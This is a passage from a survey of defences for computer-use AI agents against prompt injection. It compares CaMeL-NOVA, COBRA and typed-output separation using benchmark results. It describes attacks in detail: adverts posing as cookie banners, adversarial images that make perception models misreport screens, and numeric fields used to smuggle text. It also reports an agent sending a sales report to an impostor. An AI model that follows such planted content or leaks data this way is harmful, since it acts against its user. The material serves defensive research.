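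The claim that small models improve by up to 19% is weaker. The 19% is the relative gain from undefended UI-TARS's 24.4% to CaMeL-NOVA's 29.0%. Both scores include the 30 default passes, and CaMeL-NOVA had three attempts while the undefended agent had one. Without the default passes and with one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA scored 15.0% and the undefended agent scored 17.7%.

CaMeL-NOVA also had help from a much stronger model. The paper's cost figures list GPT-5 as the planner, so the comparison is probably between UI-TARS alone and UI-TARS with GPT-5. A conventional agent gained far more from a similar pairing. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a corrected version of the benchmark, lists 42.4% for a 7-billion-parameter vision model paired with OpenAI's o3, also limited to 15 steps. CaMeL-NOVA's one-attempt score with UI-TARS is 22.0%, even counting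 default passes. The vision models and benchmark versions differ, but the gap suggests that a planner performs much worse when it can't see the screen.

CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 tasks with three attempts, while undefended UI-TARS solved 60 with one, so CaMeL-NOVA solved at least 17 tasks that UI-TARS had failed. This suggests that a strong planner can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses without seeing any screenshots.

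The 15-step limit, which Foerster and colleagues set to save time and money, lowers the undefended scores. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 57% therefore describes tasks that Claude could finish quickly. It would probably be lower for tasks that need 50 or 100 steps, because a planner must foresee more situations in a longer task.

### The cost of planning once or at every step

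On 17 OSWorld tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, about 3.4 million compared with 1.8 million. The defended runs allowed up to five attempts per task, so a single attempt would use fewer tokens. The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 spent on model calls, because long programs require many output tokens. The researchers ran UI-TARS on their own hardware and counted it as free.

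They also built Fides-NOVA, which calls the planner again at every step, as FIDES does. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07, because each call included the full history of the task. FIDES normally hides results like these verdicts from the planner, but Fides-NOVA reveals them because the planner needs them to choose a branch. Unlimited yes/no answers could eventually reveal everything on the screen to the planner, including an attacker's text. Fides-NOVA therefore allows at most 15 actions on the screen, 70 calls of any kind, and five reuses of each stored result.

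Replanning brought little benefit. Of the 60 tasks that undefended UI-TARS had solved, Fides-NOVA solved 33.3% on the first attempt and CaMeL-NOVA solved 41.7%. With five attempts, they solved 66.7% and 65.0%. Planning at every step seems to help an ordinary agent mainly because the agent can see the screen each time. A planner that receives only whether its predictions were correct can't discover a button that those predictions didn't cover.

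### Do better planners solve the problem?

The choice of vision model mattered little, even though the models had performed very differently as undefended agents. On the same 60 tasks, given five attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 65.0% with UI-TARS, 66.7% with OpenCUA and 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the planner does the reasoning, the vision model only has to describe screens and locate buttons, which a small model can do nearly as well as a large one.

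The choice of planner mattered more. Foerster and colleagues gave nine planners the same 17 tasks, with UI-TARS as the perception model and five attempts each. GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and none of the others solved more than 6. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for navigating complicated programs. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to write almost the same plan each time, so retrying a failed task rarely helped.

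The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 tasks. GPT-5 solved just 3 on its first attempt, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 5. GPT-5's lead came from later attempts, which suggests that the variety of its plans helped as much as the quality of any single plan.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that secure planning should become more useful as reasoning models improve, with no change to the architecture. They also think OSWorld requires less reacting to the screen than people assumed. When they allowed Claude 20 attempts, its score on the tasks it had solved without the defense rose to about 73%, so most of those tasks had some plan that worked. A user or another program can also inspect the complete plan before it runs.

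*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), from a rival group, provides the best evidence from newer planners. The group adapted the system to their own test environment and call their version CaMeL-CUA. They used two planners, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna, with Qwen3.8-27B as the perception model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with no credit for repeated attempts. The first two rows show results without attacks. In the web tasks in the second row, the agent answers questions about simple sites, such as a shop or a bank, or does something on them.

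| Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B, undefended | Qwen3.8-27B, CaMeL-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna, undefended | GPT-5.6-Luna, CaMeL-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 OSWorld tasks | 58.3 | 8.3 | 58.3 | 8.3 |
| 99 web tasks | 90.9 | 9.1 | 91.9 | 19.2 |
| 42 comments and reactions, under attack | 81.7 | 61.1 | 97.6 | 73.8 |
| 65 tasks whose instructions contain the attack | 95.4 | 18.5 | 98.5 | 27.7 |

CaMeL-CUA did reasonably well only in the third row, where the agent has to post a given comment or add an upvote. For these tasks, the user's request already contains nearly everything the planner needs, and the agent uses the screen mainly to locate the right button. In the fourth row, the agent has to get information, such as how to install a package, from a forum post, a shared file or a colleague's message. CaMeL-CUA usually failed to extract it. In a typical failure, it repeatedly tried to click a link that wasn't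 clickable. It failed every Thunderbird task that took several steps and varied in its setting.

No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA in these tests. This is expected for attacks that require an extra action, but CaMeL-CUA also failed most of its tasks, which gave it fewer opportunities to do harm.

Seip and colleagues were promoting a competing design, and their OSWorld sample had only 36 tasks. Their 8.3% is 3 of those tasks, and Foerster and colleagues' one-attempt rate of 15.0% would have given about 5, so the two results are closer than they look. The undefended agents' rates changed more, from 17.7% for UI-TARS to 58.3% in the later study.

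The newer study gives limited support to the idea that better planners will close this gap. GPT-5.6-Luna did better than Qwen3.8-27B on three of the four sets, but they tied on OSWorld, and on the web tasks both scored more than 70 points below the undefended agents. Token use looked better in the newer study. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, CaMeL-CUA used a fifth as many tokens as the undefended agent, although those runs came from a narrow group of tasks.

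### Tasks that nobody can plan unseen

Some failures happen because the planner lacks information that it can't work out by reasoning. In one OSWorld task, the agent starts on a website about medicines and has to "browse the natural products database". The correct route goes through a page of drugs and medications to a list of categories, which includes a "Natural Products" link. A person could find the link by looking around the site, but the planner has to guess the route from the request alone. Gemini 3 Pro's plan left the site to look for scientific databases the model had learned about in training.

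A more capable planner might write a general search procedure for unfamiliar sites, with loops that open likely categories and go back if they turn out to be wrong. That would help with the medicines site, because the goal is clear and only the route is unknown. It would not help if the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Foerster and colleagues accept that their system, like CaMeL, rules out such tasks.

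*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary web agents, where security isn't the issue. It recommends planning fully in advance for structured, uniform pages with fixed rules, such as the forms in a content management system. The agent can then check the whole sequence of actions before it acts on a live page. The paper recommends planning step by step for pages that change, depend on other people's content or hide part of their state. An agent that manages a server, for example, may have to check that the system is healthy before it can tell whether the next click is safe.

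*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a position paper that argues for writing the program before reading any web content, gives a more optimistic estimate. It finds that all the tasks in WebArena, a popular benchmark for web agents, are compatible with this approach. For 81% of them, a fixed program would be enough, with no language model running while the agent works.

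The paper assesses what a program could do with suitable tools, whereas the OSWorld scores measure what agents did with clicks and keystrokes. It identifies the lack of such tools as the main barrier. If a shop's website offered an operation called "add this item to the basket", its effect would be clear in advance and the planner wouldn't have to find the button. Such operations would also restore the meaningful actions that CaMeL's policies need. But someone has to build them for each site or program, and much of the appeal of computer-use agents is that they work without them.

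Another option is to show the planner part of the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) hides the parts of a web page that strangers may have written, so the agent can keep its normal step-by-step loop. Seip and colleagues start with the whole screen hidden and uncover only what they can establish is trustworthy, such as menus and toolbars. With this partial view and some ways to verify outside information, the two planners completed 30.6% and 38.9% of the 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 8.3% for CaMeL-CUA. Both still fell well short of the undefended agents' 58.3%, mostly because many tasks required acting on information that the system couldn't verify.

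### Undefended agents in late 2026

The agents that a secure design has to compete with have improved quickly. In Yutori's August 2026 copy of the results for OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab's corrected version of its OSWorld benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%, each with one run and up to 100 steps. The highest entry, a framework called Intelligence-Indeed Agent that can also write code, scores 90.2%. Steel's separate tracker lists Qwen3.8 Max at 86.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest undefended agent in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, scores 62.9% with the same step limit.

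These scores overstate how smoothly the agents work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into about 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure. The remaining errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

Longer tasks remain difficult. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as having 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task needs about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. The best agent on Steel's list for OSWorld 2.0, Muse Spark 1.3, fully completes 32.0% of the tasks. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents forget constraints, overlook information that arrives partway through, and struggle when a task depends on something the screen doesn't show at first. Clicking and coding errors are no longer the main causes of failure, according to the paper.

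Those weaknesses would be worse for a planner that has to finish its program before the task begins. The program can include a check for an expected message, but not a useful response to a message whose content the planner can't predict. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for the original OSWorld already averaged 41 tool calls, and most failed on the first attempt.

Undefended agents have also become harder to hijack. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their more difficult attacks against Claude models through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten of the users' tasks. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both used emails from an address that resembled a colleague's, and the model sent a sales report to the impostor. Because the ten attacks were fixed, these results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. CaMeL-NOVA's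 guarantee against added actions also covers adaptive attackers, but the system completes fewer tasks than undefended agents do, and the gap has grown as those agents have improved.

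## What happens when the perception model is deceived

CaMeL-NOVA guarantees that only actions in the plan can run, but not that the perception model's reports are true. Most branches in its plans depend on those reports. Three groups of experiments measured what an attacker can achieve with false reports, and the last also tested a defence designed for this problem.

### False captions for a shopping agent

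Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked agents that shopped, browsed classified ads and used a copy of Reddit. The agent's user was honest, and the attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, who could alter one of their own pictures. The changes were too faint for a person to notice, and the picture took up less than 5% of the page.

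The researchers wrote 200 tasks and gave the attacker a specific goal in each. Some goals were to cause a false belief, such as a wrong price or seller name. Others were to cause an action, such as putting the attacker's product in the cart or posting a comment.

The agents' main model, which could act, received a screenshot of the page. In some versions it also received a caption for each image from a separate captioning model that anyone can download. Like a perception model, the captioner couldn't act, but its free text went straight into the main model's reasoning context.

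The main models were GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, in versions from the first half of 2024 or earlier. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Source of the captions | Captions with the attacker's content | Attacks that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openly available captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | n/a | 10% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two. Against the open captioner, the attacker had the model's parameters and could make it write whole sentences, such as an order to upvote a post before doing anything else. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-4o's parameters, so for the other rows the researchers computed the attack on four open image encoders and hoped it would also work on GPT-4o. The false content in those rows was usually a short description, such as the wrong colour for a phone. Much of the difference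 between the rows therefore reflects how easily an attacker can get a copy of the captioner.

Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time when Wu and colleagues let the attacker type text directly into a product listing. An attacker who controlled only a picture had nearly as much influence through a captioner that anyone can download.

GPT-4o didn't act on about two thirds of the false captions. It also had the screenshot, so it may sometimes have detected that the caption was wrong. A quarantined planner has no image to compare with the caption, so a free-text description might mislead it more often, although the experiment didn't test this. The screenshot may have helped less than this suggests, though. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to trust the images over conflicting text, the attack's success rate didn't fall. The same attack succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4V, which also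 had the screenshot.

### Adding a model to review the first one

Some agents have an evaluator, a second model that reviews what the agent did and can tell it to try again. When Wu and colleagues gave the evaluator accurate captions, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 31% to 25%. When the evaluator received the same false captions as the agent, the rate rose to 36%, because it approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. Similarly, for an agent that scored several possible actions before choosing one, the attack success rate was 26% when the scoring model had accurate captions and 38% when it didn't.

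The reviewer was useful only if it had information that the attacker hadn't falsified. In another test, GPT-4o captioned each image separately, and its captions replaced the open captioner's whenever the two disagreed. This cut the captioner attack's success to nearly zero. But an attacker who knew about the check could target GPT-4o's captions instead, which had carried false content 38% of the time. The check also required many extra model calls, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

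### Does an attack on one model work on another?

An attack transfers if it was computed on one model and also works on another. If attacks rarely transfer, a designer can have a second vision model check the first and expect an altered picture to fool only one of them.

The main evidence for this hope is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), who computed image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image computed against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

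Jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies. When two models had started from identical components and one had some extra training data, the jailbreak partly carried over. On a scale that rated how harmful and useful the answers were, the second model's score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model under attack. An image computed on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transfer attacks are impossible.

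Later studies succeeded in making a model describe a picture as something else, rather than trying to make it comply with harmful requests.

- *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* is an early example. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its full title a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.
- In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), a single reusable pattern for each false description worked on new pictures 61.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 56.7% with Gemini 2.0.
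- *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.
- Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report that their attack consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models. They show altered pictures that commercial models described as the attacker's chosen subject.

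In these studies, an attack succeeds when the model's description matches the attacker's chosen subject. The model doesn't have to repeat a particular sentence, as the open captioner did in Wu and colleagues' study.

The two sets of results are compatible. A false description may require only that the image encoder treat one picture as if it were another, while a jailbreak also has to change how a particular language model responds. Jia and colleagues point out that many multimodal models use encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an image classifier's input pixels carried over to other classifiers, while changes to its internal values hardly did. Image jailbreaks may fail to transfer for a similar reason, because the language model receives the picture as internal values rather than pixels.

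The attacks that transfer are the more worrying kind for a quarantine. A perception model cannot act, so an attacker gains more from making it misreport the screen than from making it comply with a harmful request. However, the high success rates come from models asked to describe a picture, whereas an agent usually receives a whole page. In a simple simulation, Wu and colleagues varied how much of the screenshot the altered picture filled and whether text described it. Their transferred attack succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was half as wide as the screenshot and had no text description, and 13% of the time when it was a sixteenth as wide and had a correct description.

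An attacker also doesn't always need transfer. Any model that can read will read a fake button.

### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering against CaMeL-NOVA. In this attack, the attacker puts something on the screen that leads the perception model to give a false report, and the interpreter then takes a branch or clicks on a position that suits the attacker.

In this threat model, the attacker knows the user's task and the planner's functions, and can roughly predict the plan. Plans are fairly easy to predict because a given website supports a limited number of tasks, and planners tend to solve them in similar ways. The standing instructions that made CaMeL-NOVA more useful, such as its routine for cookie banners, also make its plans more alike.

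Their first attack used that routine, with an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner. The plan called the perception model to locate the button that accepts cookies, and the model returned a position inside the advertisement. The agent clicked there and landed on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity held throughout, because the planner had written the click into the plan.

An attacker could also use the same trick on a page that the agent reaches after several steps, because each search for a cookie banner applies to whatever is on the screen at that moment. The planner can't tie the search to a particular page because it has no information about which page is open. Sites that host advertisements usually check where the links lead, but the researchers avoided these checks by sending the agent through a harmless site with laxer ones.

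The second attack placed an advertisement that looked like random coloured dots on the medicines website where the agent had to find the natural products database. UI-TARS, the perception model, returned the position of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was categorised as a natural product. The agent then clicked the wrong link, although both the link and the site were genuine. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a drug company could use such an attack to bring agents to its product pages. They needed the parameters of UI-TARS to compute the attack, and they demonstrated it on one example without giving a success rate.

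### Two ways to check a report

Foerster and colleagues then added two checks, which stop the task and alert the user if they detect an attack.

The first check compares the screen with the page's code. The checker is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which receives the elements listed in the code, the proposed click and the plan's instruction. Standard image advertisements from Google sit inside a frame labelled "Advertisement", so the checker can tell that a supposed cookie button is in an advertisement. But some advertisers can supply their own code as well as a picture. When the fake banner came with its own code, that code replaced the label, and the page's code supported the false report.

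The second check adds another vision model, GPT-5, which receives the screenshot, the perception model's answer and the instruction. Foerster and colleagues chose a model other than the perception model because Schaeffer and colleagues had found that image attacks rarely transfer between models.

The table shows how the checks performed on the fake cookie banners and on 17 harmless tasks. Each harmless task had up to five attempts and counts as stopped if any of them raised a false alarm.

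| | No checks | Page code | Page code and second vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake banners counted as detected | n/a | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless browser tasks stopped | n/a | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Other harmless tasks stopped | n/a | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tokens, compared with the undefended agent | 1.88 times | 5.0 times | 6.57 times |
| Model costs for the 17 tasks | $5.40 | $11.57 | $18.37 |

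The detection figures don't show which check is better, because the researchers tested the first on ordinary image advertisements and the second on harder advertisements that contain their own code. The figures may also reflect more than detection. The paper lists them as true positives, but its appendix explains the outcomes partly by how each plan handled cookies. Some attacks failed because the plan had searched only for buttons, and an ordinary image advertisement can't contain a real one. Foerster and colleagues suggest narrowing searches in this way as an easy improvement, since it gives an attacker fewer things to imitate.

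Every false alarm in the browser tasks came from checkers mistaking genuine cookie banners for fakes, even though the researchers had tuned the checkers for this one type of attack. Broader instructions would cover more attacks but stop more legitimate tasks. With 17 tasks and ten attacks, the percentages are very rough, but a defence that interrupts three of eight ordinary browsing tasks would be hard to use.

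The coloured-dot advertisement passed both checks without fooling the second vision model directly. The page's code was consistent with the screenshot, and the perception model's answer included a plausible reason for the click, so there was no obvious reason for the checker to reject it. Low transfer between models doesn't protect against this kind of attack, because the second model only has to accept the first model's explanation.

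### What the attacker still can't do

Foerster and colleagues reply that an attacker who steers branches can still trigger only actions in the plan, and can do serious harm only if the plan happens to allow it. But one false report on a page where the attacker can place content is enough to send the agent to another website or to make the task fail, which a competitor might want.

Stealing money is harder because the user's task must already include a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must falsify at least two of the perception model's reports consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends something, and the attacker must corrupt both steps.

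This limit is real but weaker for clicks than for CaMeL's named tools, because a planned click permits whatever the item at that position does. If a fake banner takes the agent to a copy of the intended site, the rest of the plan could also run there, including any step that enters the user's details.

### COBRA: checking what a click does

Some of the same researchers later proposed a defence called COBRA in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). They observe that a click has no fixed meaning, but it usually makes the browser send a web request, which does have one. The request names a site and an operation, and often includes values such as an amount or a recipient. COBRA therefore checks the request before it leaves the computer, rather than relying on the perception model to be right about the screen.

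Suppose a user asks an agent to order a spare part if it costs at most $50.

1. The planner writes a branching program before any untrusted content arrives, as in CaMeL-NOVA.
2. A second call to the planner attaches limits to each branch. The "buy" branch may contact only the parts shop, use only the shop's order operation and submit only the price that the program has read.
3. The perception model reads the price and has to return a typed output, here a number, or report that no price is visible. Suppose the real price is $80, but a planted image makes it return $40.
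4. Ordinary code compares 40 with 50 and takes the "buy" branch. The attack has worked so far.
5. The agent clicks the order button, and the browser prepares a request with $80 in its price field. A proxy, a program that all web traffic passes through, compares this with the permitted $40 and blocks the request.

A branch inside another is subject to the limits of both, and each branch's limits end when the program leaves it. Permission to order a part therefore doesn't carry over to a later step that only reads reviews.

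COBRA applies the same limits to tools that websites offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. If the user's request leaves out a critical value, such as the account to pay, COBRA asks for it before the task starts, and untrusted content can't trigger such a question later.

To limit individual operations, COBRA needs an agent sitemap, which lists the operations a website supports and the fields each one uses. The user has to approve the sitemap, and COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of it so that any change requires new approval. Without an approved sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. It would still stop a fake cookie banner from sending the agent to an unknown site. The misleading link on the medicines website would probably get through, since the click stayed on a site the user had asked for.

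The guarantee also depends on the planner writing the right limits and on the user approving accurate descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how COBRA works but can't inspect the plan for a particular run or adapt to it.

### How much COBRA blocked

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks such as bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to a patient's dosage. None of the 199 attacks they ran against COBRA succeeded. When they switched off the component that each attack was meant to test, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded.

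74 of the attacks could also be tested on agents without COBRA. An ordinary agent that chose each action after looking at the screen failed in 94.4% of cases, and a plain dual-model agent like CaMeL-NOVA failed in 89.5%. Planning in advance gave little protection against attacks designed to work within the plan. The dual-model agent also failed in 89% of a small set of attacks meant to cause an action outside the plan, even though control-flow integrity should prevent such actions. This is probably because a planned click can trigger a web request that was not part of the plan.

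STEER-Bench comes from COBRA's developers and counts an attack as successful when a harmful request or tool call breaks the limits in force at that point. COBRA's proxies block exactly those requests, which makes its score of zero less surprising. The result is useful evidence that the components of a complicated system work together as designed, but it provides little evidence about attacks that cause harm without breaking a limit.

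The developers also used four benchmarks by other groups. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, WASP covers websites, and MCPTox and MCPSecBench cover malicious or altered tools.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked | Remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 51 | None |
| WASP, without sitemaps | 21 | 5 | 14 unauthorised operations on a permitted site, 2 that depend on the meaning of free text |
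| WASP, with sitemaps | 21 | 19 | 2 that depend on the meaning of free text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 in which the tool's server secretly does something else |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 outside COBRA's scope or covered by MCPTox |

According to the paper's summary, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its threat model. Of these, 1,210 came from MCPTox, which uses poisoned tool descriptions instead of deceptive screens. The plain dual-model agent also blocked all 51 OS-Harm attacks, because they tried to add actions. WASP is the most informative of the four benchmarks for computer use. Without the sitemaps, all 14 of its attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. In one, the user asked for a comment on a software project, and the attack tried to add an access key to the user's files.

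### What COBRA costs

The proxies are ordinary software and need no model calls. Attaching limits to the plan increased token use by about 9% with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS as the perception model. This overhead is far lower than that of the checking models that Foerster and colleagues added to CaMeL-NOVA. COBRA also raised fewer false alarms, blocking legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. The 97% utility that Zingrillo and colleagues report for STEER-Bench is relative to the plain dual-model agent, so it leaves out the utility already lost by planning without seeing the screen.

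That larger cost appears in their results on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld in which agents can also use MCP tools. Each agent had up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks.

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone, or with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The first row compares a small model alone with the same model plus a much stronger planner. In the other two rows, both systems use the same model, and COBRA completed 12 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA cost $0.63 per task and the ordinary agent cost $0.29, although COBRA's figure includes repeated attempts and the ordinary agent's covers only one.

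COBRA completed 41.9% of the 86 tasks that both groups tested, while its predecessor, CaMeL-NOVA, completed 25.6%. Access to MCP tools may explain part of the difference, since these tools give the planner named operations to build on. The researchers also had GPT-5 write five plans and merge them into one before starting. This raised first-attempt successes from 78 tasks to 105, at a cost of about $0.59 per task.

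None of the websites in these utility tests had an approved sitemap, so the completion rates are for the weaker form of COBRA, which restricts sites but not operations. The strict form preserved every legitimate task in the WASP test, but that test was small and covered only GitLab and Reddit.

### Deceptions that still get through

The spare part example worked because the web request included the price. Many shops send only the item's number at checkout and calculate the total on their own servers. COBRA then has no price to check and must rely on what the perception model read from the screen. A fake price in an advertisement or a review could make that reading wrong, and the user could pay $80 for the part even though every request was within its limits.

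The same applies to any content that is harmful because of what it means. If the user asks the agent to post a comment, the proxy can check where the comment goes but not whether its text is offensive. The proxy also can't detect a malicious server that accepts a valid tool call and does something else. Desktop programs that write files or send mail without a web request bypass the proxies, although the fixed plan still limits which steps the agent takes.

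The largest practical obstacle is that websites rarely publish sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues built a program that explores a site and drafts its sitemap. The unedited drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 OSWorld-MCP tasks that used outside websites, and for 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit. Someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes. The site's owner is best placed to do this, but owners who earn money from human visitors have little reason to make their sites easier for agents to use.

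## Letting only numbers, yes/no answers and fixed choices through

COBRA accepts a price from its perception model only as a number, so a sentence planted on the screen can't get through. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a general defence on this restriction. Willison's controller could already pass typed outputs to the planner, but Jacob and colleagues tested how much an agent can do with them. The results below come from a later revision of the September 2025 paper, with newer models.

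Their quarantined model may send the planner four types of value:

- an integer
- a decimal number
- true or false
- one item from a list of text options that the developer has written and checked in advance

An injected instruction needs words that the attacker chooses. Numbers and yes/no answers contain no words, and a fixed list of choices contains only the developer's words. The quarantined model can return several of these values in a form, and software enforces the format. It can also store free text in variables that the planner can't read. The planner can send anything to the quarantined model, because that model doesn't choose the agent's actions.

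### A bug report reduced to line numbers

In the most demanding of their three case studies, an agent repairs software after reading a bug report. Anyone can file a report on a public project, so an attacker could add a line telling the agent to insert malicious code. The defended version works in five steps:

1. A quarantined model reads the report and investigates the code. It can run commands, unlike the quarantined models described so far, but only in its own copy of the project.
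2. It fills in a form with one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of suspicious passages of code. For each passage, it gives a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected source of the bug".
3. A trusted model receives the form and a clean copy of the project, and writes three possible repair plans in ordinary language. Nothing from the report can appear in the plans, because this model never receives it.
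4. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. Another trusted model receives the form and the chosen plan, and repairs a clean copy.

The other two studies use simpler forms. In one, a shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, rating how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. In the other, a calendar agent receives the times someone proposed by email, chosen from a fixed set of slots.

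| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction didn't reduce performance when a few scores or times were all the planner needed. With it, the bug-repair agent had about a third fewer successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to details in the reports that the form couldn't express. They also needed considerable testing to settle on that form.

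Jacob and colleagues argue that under strict separation, the planner would learn nothing from the report and have to guess what the bug was. They didn't measure this, but some of them later did in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). There, a strictly separated agent using GPT-5.2 repaired none of 232 bugs, and no attack on it succeeded. The two papers used different selections from the same benchmark, so 45% and zero aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for the selection to explain.

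### How much an answer can carry

If an answer must be one of *N* possible values, it carries at most

*C* = log₂ *N*

bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this formula to the boundary around a language model. Nobody can reliably predict what a manipulated model will write, but a program that accepts only *N* answers limits the capacity whatever the model does.

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum bits |
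|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight choices | 8 | 3 |
| A position on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen | 2,073,600 | 21 |
| 100 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,561 |

In the last row, each token can carry log₂ 50,000, or about 15.61 bits, so 100 tokens can carry about 1,561 bits. Most 100-token sequences are gibberish, so an attacker who needs readable text has fewer to choose from.

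The bug-repair form can carry more information than its plain fields suggest. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, each passage listed in the form takes 35 bits, with 12 for the file number, 3 for the role and 10 for each of the two line numbers. A list of ten passages could carry 350 bits, enough for 50 characters of text at 7 bits each. A long list of numbers could therefore encode a sentence, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. Numbers also need a limited range, since a single 300-digit integer can carry nearly 1,000 bits.

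### One bit can approve a payment

Capacity measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad those outcomes are. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay an £8,000 invoice if the photographed delivery note has a signature. If a forged or altered picture makes the perception model return a false yes to the planner, that one bit causes the company to pay for goods that never arrived. A false choice among eight categories in a photo album carries three bits but might only put a picture in the wrong folder.

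Costa and colleagues include the type of an answer in the FIDES label. They rank yes/no below a list of options and a list below free text, so a policy can accept the narrower types more readily. For the invoice, the policy would also need to depend on what the yes allows. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

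### Why repeated questions add up

Twenty yes/no answers can form more than a million combinations. A planner could read a name by asking about it letter by letter, since five yes/no answers are enough to identify any of 26 letters. At that rate, 500 answers would let through 100 letters of the attacker's text. Even if the answers never spell anything, the planner may choose each question based on the last answer, so a series of false answers can lead it far from what the user wanted.

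A limit on the number of questions helps, but it has to cover the whole task. If an agent may ask five questions about each item on a page, with up to ten options each, the answers about one item carry at most 16.6 bits, but the answers about fifty items could carry up to 830 bits.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also limit an attacker's influence if each answer comes from a different source. The shopping agent sends reviews to the quarantined model one at a time and uses the median score. An attacker who controls one review can falsify only that review's scores, and would need to control about half of the reviews to set the median at will.

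### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

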